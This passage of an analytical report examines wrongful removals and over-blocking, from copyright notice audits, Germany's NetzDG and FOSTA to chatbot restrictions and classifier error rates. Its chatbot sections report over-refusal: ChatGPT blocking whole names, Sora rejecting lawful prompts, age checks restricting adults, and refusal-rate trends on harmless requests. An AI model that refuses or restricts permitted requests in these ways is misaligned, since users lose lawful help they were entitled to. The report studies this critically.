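Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, used software to check about three million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015. At least 5.5% contained a complaint that did not describe the copyrighted work, and 9.8% contained one that listed no web address to remove. Most of these empty complaints came from large professional senders, including about 2.8 million from the British music trade body.

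An empty complaint cannot remove anything, so these errors are better evidence of how careful senders are than of how much speech was lost. They may even result from caution. Seng suggests that some senders' software deleted doubtful addresses before sending the notice but left the empty complaint in place. It was impractical to judge the claims themselves at this scale. Google usually acted within a day, but Lumen published notices about a week after they were sent, and by then the link and the page were often gone.

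None of these audits covers notices sent after 2018, and Seng's data end in 2015, so they cannot show how accurate complaints have become since language models made it very easy to write a convincing legal letter. This could help individuals like Miller choose the right legal procedure, or help people send more bad complaints.

### From a doubtful complaint to a wrongful removal

A doubtful complaint leads to a wrongful removal only if the service grants it and the material is lawful. The first condition makes little difference for Google, which reported granting 97.5% of requests in 2011–2012 and more than 98% in 2015, according to Seng. If Google also granted 97.5% in 2013, the share of removals that rested on doubtful requests was between about 27% (if every rejected request was doubtful) and about 29% (if none was).

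Other services may differ a great deal. Twitter granted 74% of the requests it received in the second half of 2015. If 28.4% of those requests were doubtful, the doubtful share of its removals would be about 3% if Twitter rejected only doubtful requests and 38% if it rejected only sound ones.

The second condition matters even for Google. A sender who fails to identify a film properly may still have found a pirated copy, and a remix that might be fair use might also be infringing. Even a request that names the wrong work can lead to the removal of unlawful material. One agent for Paramount reported a copy of *Anchorman* as a copy of *An Officer and a Gentleman*, but Paramount owned both films. Some requests could not have affected speech, such as the 57,555 that one agency sent about file-sharing sites that had already closed. Urban and colleagues therefore say that the doubtful requests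 needed human review, not that they were all invalid.

Urban and Quilter's 31% figure may describe material that Google actually removed, since the Stanford Center for Internet and Society says Google had agreed to act on the notices they studied. The figure still counts doubtful cases rather than proven errors. The audits therefore support the conclusion that a large minority of Google's copyright removals deserved a check they did not get. It is unknown how many of those removals a court would have reversed.

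### Names that ChatGPT would not print

Complaints to AI developers can have a similar effect. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then stop with an error message when it reached the name. Users soon found other names that triggered the error, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

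Some of these people had an obvious grievance. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose it. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, had reportedly used European privacy law to request the removal of information about him. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had not asked for a block. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, but it did not publicly explain every other case. Complaints therefore probably explain some of the blocked names, but this is unproven for the rest.

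The block applied to a string of letters, so it affected everyone with the same name. A teacher with a David Mayer in class could not have ChatGPT sort the class list, and a user could not ask about an unrelated historian called David Mayer. The block also stopped ChatGPT from making true statements about Hood, including that he had exposed the bribery. Similarly, the Indian search engine that received a complaint about three home pages removed thousands of others. In both cases the company chose a measure that was easy to apply but much broader than the complaint required.

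Mayer's name worked again within days of the publicity, but the other names stayed blocked longer. Journalists had already run into the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, so it lasted more than a year. The names worked for developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which suggests that the block was a filter on ChatGPT and not something the model had learned. Such a filter is easy to remove, so the delay probably had more to do with OpenAI's priorities than with technical difficulty.

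### Song lyrics, characters and likenesses

Copyright owners have obtained broader and more formal limits. In October 2023, Universal Music and other publishers sued Anthropic, partly because Claude would reproduce their song lyrics. In an agreement the court approved in January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate if the publishers reported a failure. Like the Indian news site, Anthropic conceded material of little value to it but fought a demand that mattered to its business. The publishers had also asked for a temporary ban on training new models on their lyrics, which the judge refused in March 2025.

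This arrangement is narrower than notice and takedown in one way, because a court supervised it and both sides had lawyers. But the safeguard applies to every user and every future request, while a takedown notice usually concerns one copy of a work. The safeguard may block both a student who wants to quote a verse in an essay and someone who wants a free songbook. The people whose lawful requests it blocks had no part in the case. Their number depends on how well the safeguard separates a short quotation from a full copy, which cannot be determined from the agreement.

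Image and video tools raise the same problem with characters. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, copyright owners had to ask to have their characters kept out. Users filled the app with well-known cartoon figures, and studios and their trade association objected. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners more control, closer to an opt-in system. Users then complained that the app was rejecting many more prompts for "similarity to third-party content". Some of those prompts presumably asked for parodies or for characters that merely resembled famous ones, but it is impossible to tell from user complaints what share were lawful.

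A licence can lift a block of this kind without anyone deciding whether the blocked requests were lawful. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora use more than 200 of its characters. A copyright owner can therefore use a block to negotiate a licence as well as to stop copying, which gives the owner a reason to ask for a broad block.

In October 2025, OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful videos. OpenAI acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses are used. A block on every depiction of King stops a history teacher's reconstruction as well as a mocking video. OpenAI called the block a pause while it improved its safeguards, and gave no end date.

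The evidence from platforms predicts that AI developers will often respond to a complaint with the easiest measure, and that this measure will also block lawful requests the complainant never mentioned. The blocked names clearly fit this prediction, and the limits on characters and likenesses probably do too. But these few cases became public because they were strange or involved famous people, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The platform audits also suggest that a few persistent complainants could account for a large share of such blocks. Testing that would require an archive of complaints to AI developers like the one Lumen keeps for Google.

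## What happens when laws add deadlines and fines

Some newer laws add a deadline and a fine to notice and takedown. Under the decision rule described earlier, this should lead services to remove more lawful material too. Germany's NetzDG is the best test because it took effect on a known date, covered only large social networks and did not apply in neighboring Austria.

### Germany's NetzDG

The NetzDG applied to commercial networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. It required them to act on complaints about about 20 existing speech offenses, such as incitement and defamation, and created no new ones. The 24-hour deadline covered "manifestly" unlawful posts, which the government described as those that can be recognized as illegal without in-depth examination. Heldt (2019) objects in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* that this leaves open what counts as in-depth.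 The maximum fine was €5 million for an individual and €50 million for a company.

The threat was weaker than it looks from those numbers. Authorities could fine a network for running a bad complaints system, but not for one wrong decision or one missed deadline. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* describes an argument by the legal scholar Eifert that collateral censorship therefore doesn't arise. The paper adds that the law required networks to check whether posts were unlawful, so a network that removed them without checking might itself break the law. But it also accepts that a network punished only for systematic under-removal still has a reason to remove doubtful posts. In the formula, leaving up one doubtful post added almost nothing to L, but a policy of leaving such posts up could add a lot.

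According to *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021), the only fine in force by September 2021 was €5 million against Facebook. The fine was for faulty reporting, not for leaving a post up.

The networks rejected most complaints. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed 27.1% of reported items, Facebook 21.2% and Twitter 10.8%, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. In the second half, Twitter removed 9% (23,165 of 256,462 items) and YouTube about 22%, based on counts from the European Audiovisual Observatory. YouTube had 75 people handling these complaints, and each received about 26 per working day, few enough for someone to look at each one.

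The networks clearly did not accept every NetzDG complaint without question, whereas Google granted nearly all copyright requests for its search engine. Heldt sees no sign of the feared overblocking in the networks' numbers, though the reports contained too little information to settle the question.

A network can remove a small share of reported posts and still remove many wrongly. Suppose it receives complaints about 100 posts and removes 20. If 20 of the 100 were illegal, it may have made no mistakes. If only five were illegal, at least 15 of the removed posts were lawful. This is why scholars could cite the same removal rate, about a quarter, as evidence both for and against overblocking.

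There is better evidence that the networks kept leaving up illegal posts. In a German government test in 2016 and 2017, before the law, Facebook removed 39% of 200 reported illegal items, YouTube 90% and Twitter 1%, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremism. The group's own 2020 investigation found that networks, especially YouTube, still often left up manifestly illegal posts after a complaint. A network can both remove legal posts and leave up illegal ones, but often leaving up manifestly illegal posts is hard to reconcile with a policy of removing anything doubtful.

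### Fewer hateful tweets

Two research teams used the law's introduction as a natural experiment. Andres and Slivko compared Twitter users in Germany who followed the far-right AfD with users in Austria who followed its counterpart, the FPÖ. Twitter's rules applied to both groups, but the NetzDG applied only in Germany. They scored tweets from 1,337 users whose location they could establish, using Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how hateful or insulting a text is. The law reduced the number of original hateful tweets about migration by about 10%, or roughly one insulting tweet per user every two months. Tweets on other subjects did not change.

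*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) instead compares German users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with other German users. Among the most toxic quarter of users, the average toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by 19%, though these users did not tweet less. Use of the affected platforms rose by about 8% relative to sites outside the law and to the same platforms abroad, so the law does not seem to have driven people away.

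Neither study measures wrongful removal. Perspective scores how offensive a text is, not whether it is illegal. It gives "I don't like refugees" a score of 0.41 out of 1 and "Refugees are trash" a score of 0.8, but a court would have to decide whether the second is a crime. If Twitter had deleted thousands of rude but lawful tweets, the average score would have fallen and the law would have appeared to work. Both teams collected tweets long after users had posted them, so they could not tell whether a lower score came from Twitter deleting offensive tweets or from people writing fewer of them.

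The studies disagree about whether the effect extended beyond tweets about migration. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the most toxic users became less toxic in general, while Andres and Slivko found a change only in tweets about migration. This may be because the first team started with people who were already toxic on many subjects and the second with people who followed a political party.

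A later audit found little sign that the law affected removals. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, using Twitter's own definition of hate. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. This share was about 2.6 percentage points higher than for other tweets, a difference small enough to be due to chance. German was the only language in the sample covered by a law like the NetzDG, but the team found no link between a tweet's language and its removal.

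This test could detect only large differences. Elon Musk also bought Twitter during those five months and cut its staff, and most of the tweets had probably drawn no NetzDG complaint. By the audit's estimate, preventing 80% of user engagement with German hate speech would have cost about $21 million a year. That is less than half the maximum fine, so a company that expected to pay that fine would have spent the money.

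### Deleted comments in three countries

The strongest-looking evidence of overblocking comes from *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech. The think tank monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and news media, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, its software recorded the comments every eight to ten minutes to track which ones disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then judged whether random samples of the deleted comments were legal under each country's criminal law.

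| | Share of comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

Of the three countries, Germany had the toughest law and the highest share of deleted comments that were lawful. Mchangama, who runs the think tank, suggests in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (2024) that fear of fines may have made platforms too cautious. He also mentions other possible causes, including platforms' own broader hate speech rules and media pressure.

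The study can't attribute the deletions to the law, mainly because it could not determine whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter deleted a comment. Mchangama points out that Meta, Facebook's owner, finds nearly 95% of the hate speech it acts on without a user report. But that is a share of Meta's own actions, so it doesn't show how many of the deleted comments Meta removed.

The comments counted as lawful also include many that any service would delete. The researchers classed spam as lawful, including offers of love spells and fake donations, and did not check for breaches of marketing law. More than half of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions, which services have less obvious reason to remove, though users may have deleted some of these themselves.

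The comparison between countries doesn't isolate the law's effect either. On Facebook, the share of comments deleted from German pages was about half the share deleted from French pages, the opposite of what the theory predicts. French law also makes more kinds of defamation a crime, so more of the deleted French comments would count as illegal regardless of what the platforms did. In Denmark, which had no equivalent of the NetzDG, a similar 2020 study of five media pages on Facebook found that 98.9% of deleted comments were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube.

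A better test would have compared the same pages before and after a change in the law. Such a change came soon after the study ended. According to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*, the NetzDG stopped applying to YouTube on August 25, 2023, when the DSA took precedence.

### Legal pressure inside house rules

Even a perfect record of who deleted what might not show how many removals the law caused, because platforms can cite their own rules when they remove illegal posts. Under the NetzDG, most networks considered German law only if a reported post had passed their own rules, so a post that broke both counted as a breach of the rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).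 That figure reflects only the rule a platform cited, so the law may account for more than 1% of removals.

A platform can also respond to a law by rewriting its rules. If it bans a whole category of posts to avoid judging which ones are illegal, every later removal from that category counts as enforcing its terms, not as overblocking. But platforms would ban spam, nudity and abuse for commercial reasons even without a law, and we can't tell from the 99% figure which motive was behind the rules.

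### FOSTA and the Take It Down Act

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), a 2018 US law, showed how quickly a service can change its rules under legal pressure. FOSTA removed Section 230 protection against some sex trafficking claims. It also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

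Congress passed the bill on March 21, 2018. Within two days, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, saying it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Most of those ads came from adults looking for a date, which is lawful. Reddit banned several forums about escorts and sex work in the same week. Both sites acted before the president signed the bill on April 11.

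These companies reacted to the possible penalty rather than to enforcement. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once. The authorities had already taken the best-known target, the advertising site Backpage, offline on April 6, using older laws. In 2023 a federal appeals court read FOSTA narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution. Craigslist may therefore have given up more than the law required, but site owners who waited five years for that ruling would have risked prison.

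Craigslist deleted a product, which neither a removal rate nor an appeal rate would capture, because there were no later ads to judge. Two companies' quick decisions are also only anecdotes, but their timing makes the law a much more convincing cause than it is for the German comments.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 again relies on individual complaints. It covers intimate images, including AI-made fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek $53,088 per violation (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). The law protects platforms from liability when they remove a lawful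 image in good faith, according to the National Law Review, and it gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice process for contesting the removal.

If one missed removal in a thousand led to the full penalty, L would be about $53. A platform that loses $1 by removing a lawful image would then do best to remove anything with more than about a 2% chance of being unlawful. Most people who report an intimate picture of themselves are presumably telling the truth, so p may be far above 2% anyway. The risk of wrongful removal comes from the minority of requests about lawful pornography, news photographs or pictures that merely embarrass someone.

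Early enforcement has concerned only under-removal. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that the FTC wrote to at least 15 companies on May 11 to remind them of the deadline and warned a dozen on May 20 that they appeared to be breaking the law. The agency's complaints website accepts reports of platforms that ignored a valid removal request or provide no way to submit one (FTC, 2026). These categories don't cover the removal of lawful images, so even a full count of the complaints would not measure how often that happens.

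### Lawsuits and laws on chatbots

AI developers have faced similar pressure over self-harm, minors and companionship. The first major case was *Garcia*, mentioned earlier, against Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. The same day, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline, and changes to reduce suggestive content for minors. Two Texas families sued the company that December, and within days it announced a separate model for teenagers.

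Character.AI made its largest change in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and start checking ages. Like Craigslist, it withdrew a product instead of trying to sort good conversations from bad ones. The company attributed the decision partly to news reports and questions from regulators. It also had little to lose, since minors made up less than 10% of its users, according to its chief executive, Karandeep Anand. In January 2026, it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

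OpenAI also added restrictions after a lawsuit. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In September, it introduced parental controls, and Altman announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and treat them as minors when in doubt. ChatGPT would not flirt with minors or discuss suicide with them, even to help with a story. OpenAI introduced the age estimates in January 2026.

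Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press reported that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such bans, while others had changed nothing. That October, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to software. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

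The day after California's governor signed that law, Altman announced that OpenAI could now relax most of ChatGPT's restrictions because it had better tools. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive to make sure we were being careful with mental health issues", and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. He also promised erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI later postponed it.

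Altman attributed the change to caution about mental health. He may be sincere, but a company being sued has good reason not to describe a safety change as a response to the lawsuit. We can't tell the cause from the timing, because the lawsuits, the news of the deaths and the public anger all came at once. Meta also restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers in August 2025, after a Reuters investigation and a senator's inquiry, which suggests that bad publicity can have the same effect without a lawsuit over a death.

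The loosening fits the decision rule better than it fits a general fear of liability. With one policy for everyone, the risk that a user is a vulnerable child leads a developer to restrict answers for adults who ask the same question. An age check splits users into two groups with different values of p, so the developer can restrict answers for one group and loosen restrictions for the other. But some adults end up in the wrong group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the adults. It then restricts 135 people, and 45 of them, or a third, are adults.

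Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger limits and parental controls, in August. On October 14, eight more states sued in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The eight suits therefore test the same legal theory and are not independent judgments that ChatGPT is dangerous.

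OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The claims are still only allegations, but OpenAI has reason to take them seriously. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits came soon after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

### One subject at a time

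While these restrictions spread, assistants' refusals of harmless requests generally fell between 2024 and 2025. If legal pressure had made developers more cautious about everything, refusals should have risen or at least fallen more slowly. The trend is therefore evidence against a large wider effect from lawsuits, though developers were also improving their models and competing for customers, which could have masked a smaller one.

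The average refusal rate can fall even as refusals on one subject rise. Suppose self-harm accounts for 1% of test prompts, and the refusal rate on those prompts rises from 10% to 60% while the rate on all other prompts falls from 10% to 5%. The overall rate still falls, from 10% to about 5.6%. Researchers using most benchmarks would also miss the change because they usually run them through a developer's programming interface, where the limits on teenagers' accounts may not apply.

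The platform evidence predicts that companies facing lawsuits and fines will restrict mainly the subjects and users involved, often by removing a feature or changing a rule. The response to FOSTA fits this prediction closely. The German evidence is mixed, since one Twitter study found an effect only on tweets about migration and the other found a broader effect. The chatbot restrictions also fit, because they concentrated on minors, suicide and romance. But they come from a handful of companies, and nobody has measured how many harmless requests they blocked.

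The October 2026 complaints allow a more precise test because they add a subject, medical advice to adults. If legal pressure affects only the subject it targets, OpenAI's models should begin to refuse harmless questions about drugs and symptoms more often, while their refusals of harmless questions about chemistry or computer security should follow their previous trend. Models from developers the states have not sued would serve as the comparison group, as Austria did for Germany.

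## Wrongful blocks by automated classifiers

Complaints, fines and lawsuits change how cautious a company wants to be. But large services use software to make most individual moderation decisions, and it blocks some acceptable material even when nobody has complained. This software usually relies on classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled examples to sort items into categories.

### How a score becomes a block

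A classifier gives each post or request a score for how much it resembles the material the service wants to stop. The service chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the service needs a classifier that better separates the scores of harmful and harmless items.

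The share of blocks that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A filter with 95% recall blocks 9,500 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also blocks 49,950 of the 9,990,000 harmless requests, so 84% of its blocks are wrong.

The developer could raise the threshold. The last column below assumes that recall then falls to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.05%.

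| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful blocks | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 84% | 38% |

The higher threshold lets through about 30 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Under the earlier decision rule, it is the better choice if a miss is less than 30 times as bad for the developer as a wrongful refusal. With L at 99 and B at 1, the developer would keep the lower threshold, even though most of its blocks are wrong.

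The same filter is much more precise when more of the material it scans is harmful. If 10% of the requests were harmful, the lower threshold would produce 950,000 correct blocks and 45,000 wrongful ones, so fewer than 5% of the blocks would be wrong. A platform that scans only posts that users have reported can therefore achieve high precision with a classifier that would have low precision if it scanned every post.

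### Two companies that changed their settings

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos and people to decide on many of them, and these reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that when the pandemic sent reviewers home, the company let software remove more videos by itself rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. It knew that this would remove more acceptable videos. YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

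The 2020 figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The last column covers a later quarter and comes from Google's *Transparency Report* as of March 2025.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
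| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,453 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,301 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Uploaders appealed about 3% of removals in both the first and second quarters of 2020, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The additional 5.8 million removals came with 120,000 additional reinstatements, or about 2.1%, nearly three times the earlier rate. Reinstatements include only mistakes that someone contested. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. That gave uploaders less reason to appeal, so the true increase in errors may have been larger. The polling company YouGov reported that YouTube later brought human moderators back.

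Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that 10% to 20% of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Starting in January 2025, Meta raised its thresholds for removing content, switched off some of its least accurate systems and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

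Slightly more harmful material got through. Meta's estimate of how often violent and graphic content appears on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 30% to 50%. Meta attributes the rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content.

A company that removes half as much content with the same precision makes half as many mistakes, so a halving of mistakes doesn't by itself show that the classifiers improved. Facebook's removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Precision is a better test. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, compared with the 80% to 90% implied for December 2024. If Meta measured both the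 same way, its decisions became somewhat more accurate.

Meta's figures also show the base-rate effect in practice. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the company's removals that quarter was wrong, but it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Software can also fail suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the following quarter.

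### What eight platforms published

In early 2026, platforms published their first transparency reports using a common EU template (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The largest platforms must report the precision and recall of their automated moderation, as well as its accuracy, which is the share of all decisions to block or let through that are correct. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the overall figures for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The last column below was calculated for this report from the other three.

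| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
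| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube advertising | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Accuracy is the least informative of these measures. The filter in the example above is 99.5% accurate at the lower threshold, but a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate, because only one request in 1,000 is harmful. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed 48% of the material that broke its rules.

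The three measures together indicate what kind of material each platform tested. If all three describe the same set of items, the share that broke the rules is:

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

Dividing the overall error rate by the number of errors (misses and wrongful blocks) per rule-breaking item gives the share of tested items that broke the rules. For Facebook this share is 1% or less, which is plausible for ordinary posts. For TikTok it is about 96%, so TikTok probably tested mostly videos that it already suspected. Blocking every video in such a set would give a precision of 96%, and TikTok's reported 97.6% is barely higher. Its figures imply that it wrongly blocked roughly 60% of the few acceptable videos in the set, although rounding makes this estimate imprecise. Ordinary TikTok videos face a much lower risk of being wrongly blocked.

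Snapchat's reported accuracy, precision and recall cannot all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than the figure it reported. Snapchat and TikTok also reported results by country when the template asked for results by language, and averaging across countries might have distorted their totals. Ranking the platforms by precision would therefore be a mistake.

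YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is the strangest figure. Taken literally, it means that YouTube's automated systems caught 15 of every 10,000 items that broke the rules. But Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the previous six months, says that automated systems are the first to detect the vast majority of the content YouTube acts on. It also says that this software sends suspicious videos to human reviewers and acts by itself only in some cases. Recall would be tiny if YouTube counted only the videos that software removed by itself, but divided that number by all videos that broke the rules.

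YouTube may also have entered the wrong number. Google's report estimates that 0.14% to 0.15% of views in the second quarter of 2025 went to videos that broke the rules, and 0.15% written as a decimal is 0.0015. That could be a coincidence, but either way the figure is poor evidence that YouTube's software misses almost everything.

Facebook's precision of 0.96 means 4% of its blocks were wrong. It reported taking 171.81 million actions in the EU on its own initiative to enforce its terms in the second half of 2025, though an EU database lists 183.87 million. Four percent of the lower number is about 6.9 million wrongful actions, or 37,000 a day.

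This calculation assumes that the 4% applies equally to every kind of action, including any that people decided. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns against that assumption, because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. Meta therefore calculates errors separately for each category and then adds them up. Many of the EU actions also appear to concern accounts, not posts. If the worldwide precision of 91% applied, the total would be about 15.5 million. That precision may be lower because it covers both human and automated decisions. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label samples of removed content, according to *Precision* (2025). Several million mistakes in six months is a reasonable estimate, but these figures cannot support a more exact one.

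### Content ID and false ownership

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares uploads with audio and video files that copyright owners supply. A match automatically creates a claim, and the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track its viewing figures. The system produced about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Owners chose to collect revenue on more than 90% of claims, so at most about 250 million could have blocked a video.

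Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of the disputes, defeating about 0.35% of all claims. The true share of wrongful claims could be lower or higher. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that uploaders also win if the claimant lets 30 days pass, so some of the defeated claims may have been valid. Some undisputed claims may also have been wrong. If they were wrong as often as the disputed ones, YouTube would have processed about 1.7 billion wrongful claims, which is implausible, but the published figures do not rule it out.

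In 2024, uploaders disputed manual copyright claims on YouTube about twice as often as automated ones (1.13% versus 0.54%), according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. This may be because people handle the cases that are too difficult for the software.

In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested YouTube's Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The first figure is the false positive rate for the test videos, not the share of all claims that are wrong. They found the matching technology advanced and blamed the wrongful claims on "copyright trolls", who claim rights they don't have. Someone who falsely claims a public-domain recording can collect the advertising revenue from other people's videos that use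 it, and better matching would only help them find more videos to claim.

An AI developer that blocks lyrics or characters by matching them against files from copyright owners could have the same problem. The developer would need to check who owns a work as well as whether an answer resembles it.

### Dialect and identity

An average false positive rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one cause to the training data, a collection of Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, because people often used it as an insult. A classifier trained on these comments learned to associate the word with toxicity, so it gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements in which people described themselves as gay.

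The labels can also be biased. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that one classifier marked about 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white users. Human labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in. A company that tests a classifier against biased labels would count some of these wrongful blocks as correct, so its published precision would be too high.

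Words that are insulting from strangers can be friendly within a group. For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored tweets with Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier. It rated some drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The study measured scores, not removals, but a platform that relied on such scores would have been more likely to block those drag queens than the white nationalists.

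Newer systems still had these problems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also missed hateful messages in coded language, so changing the threshold would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

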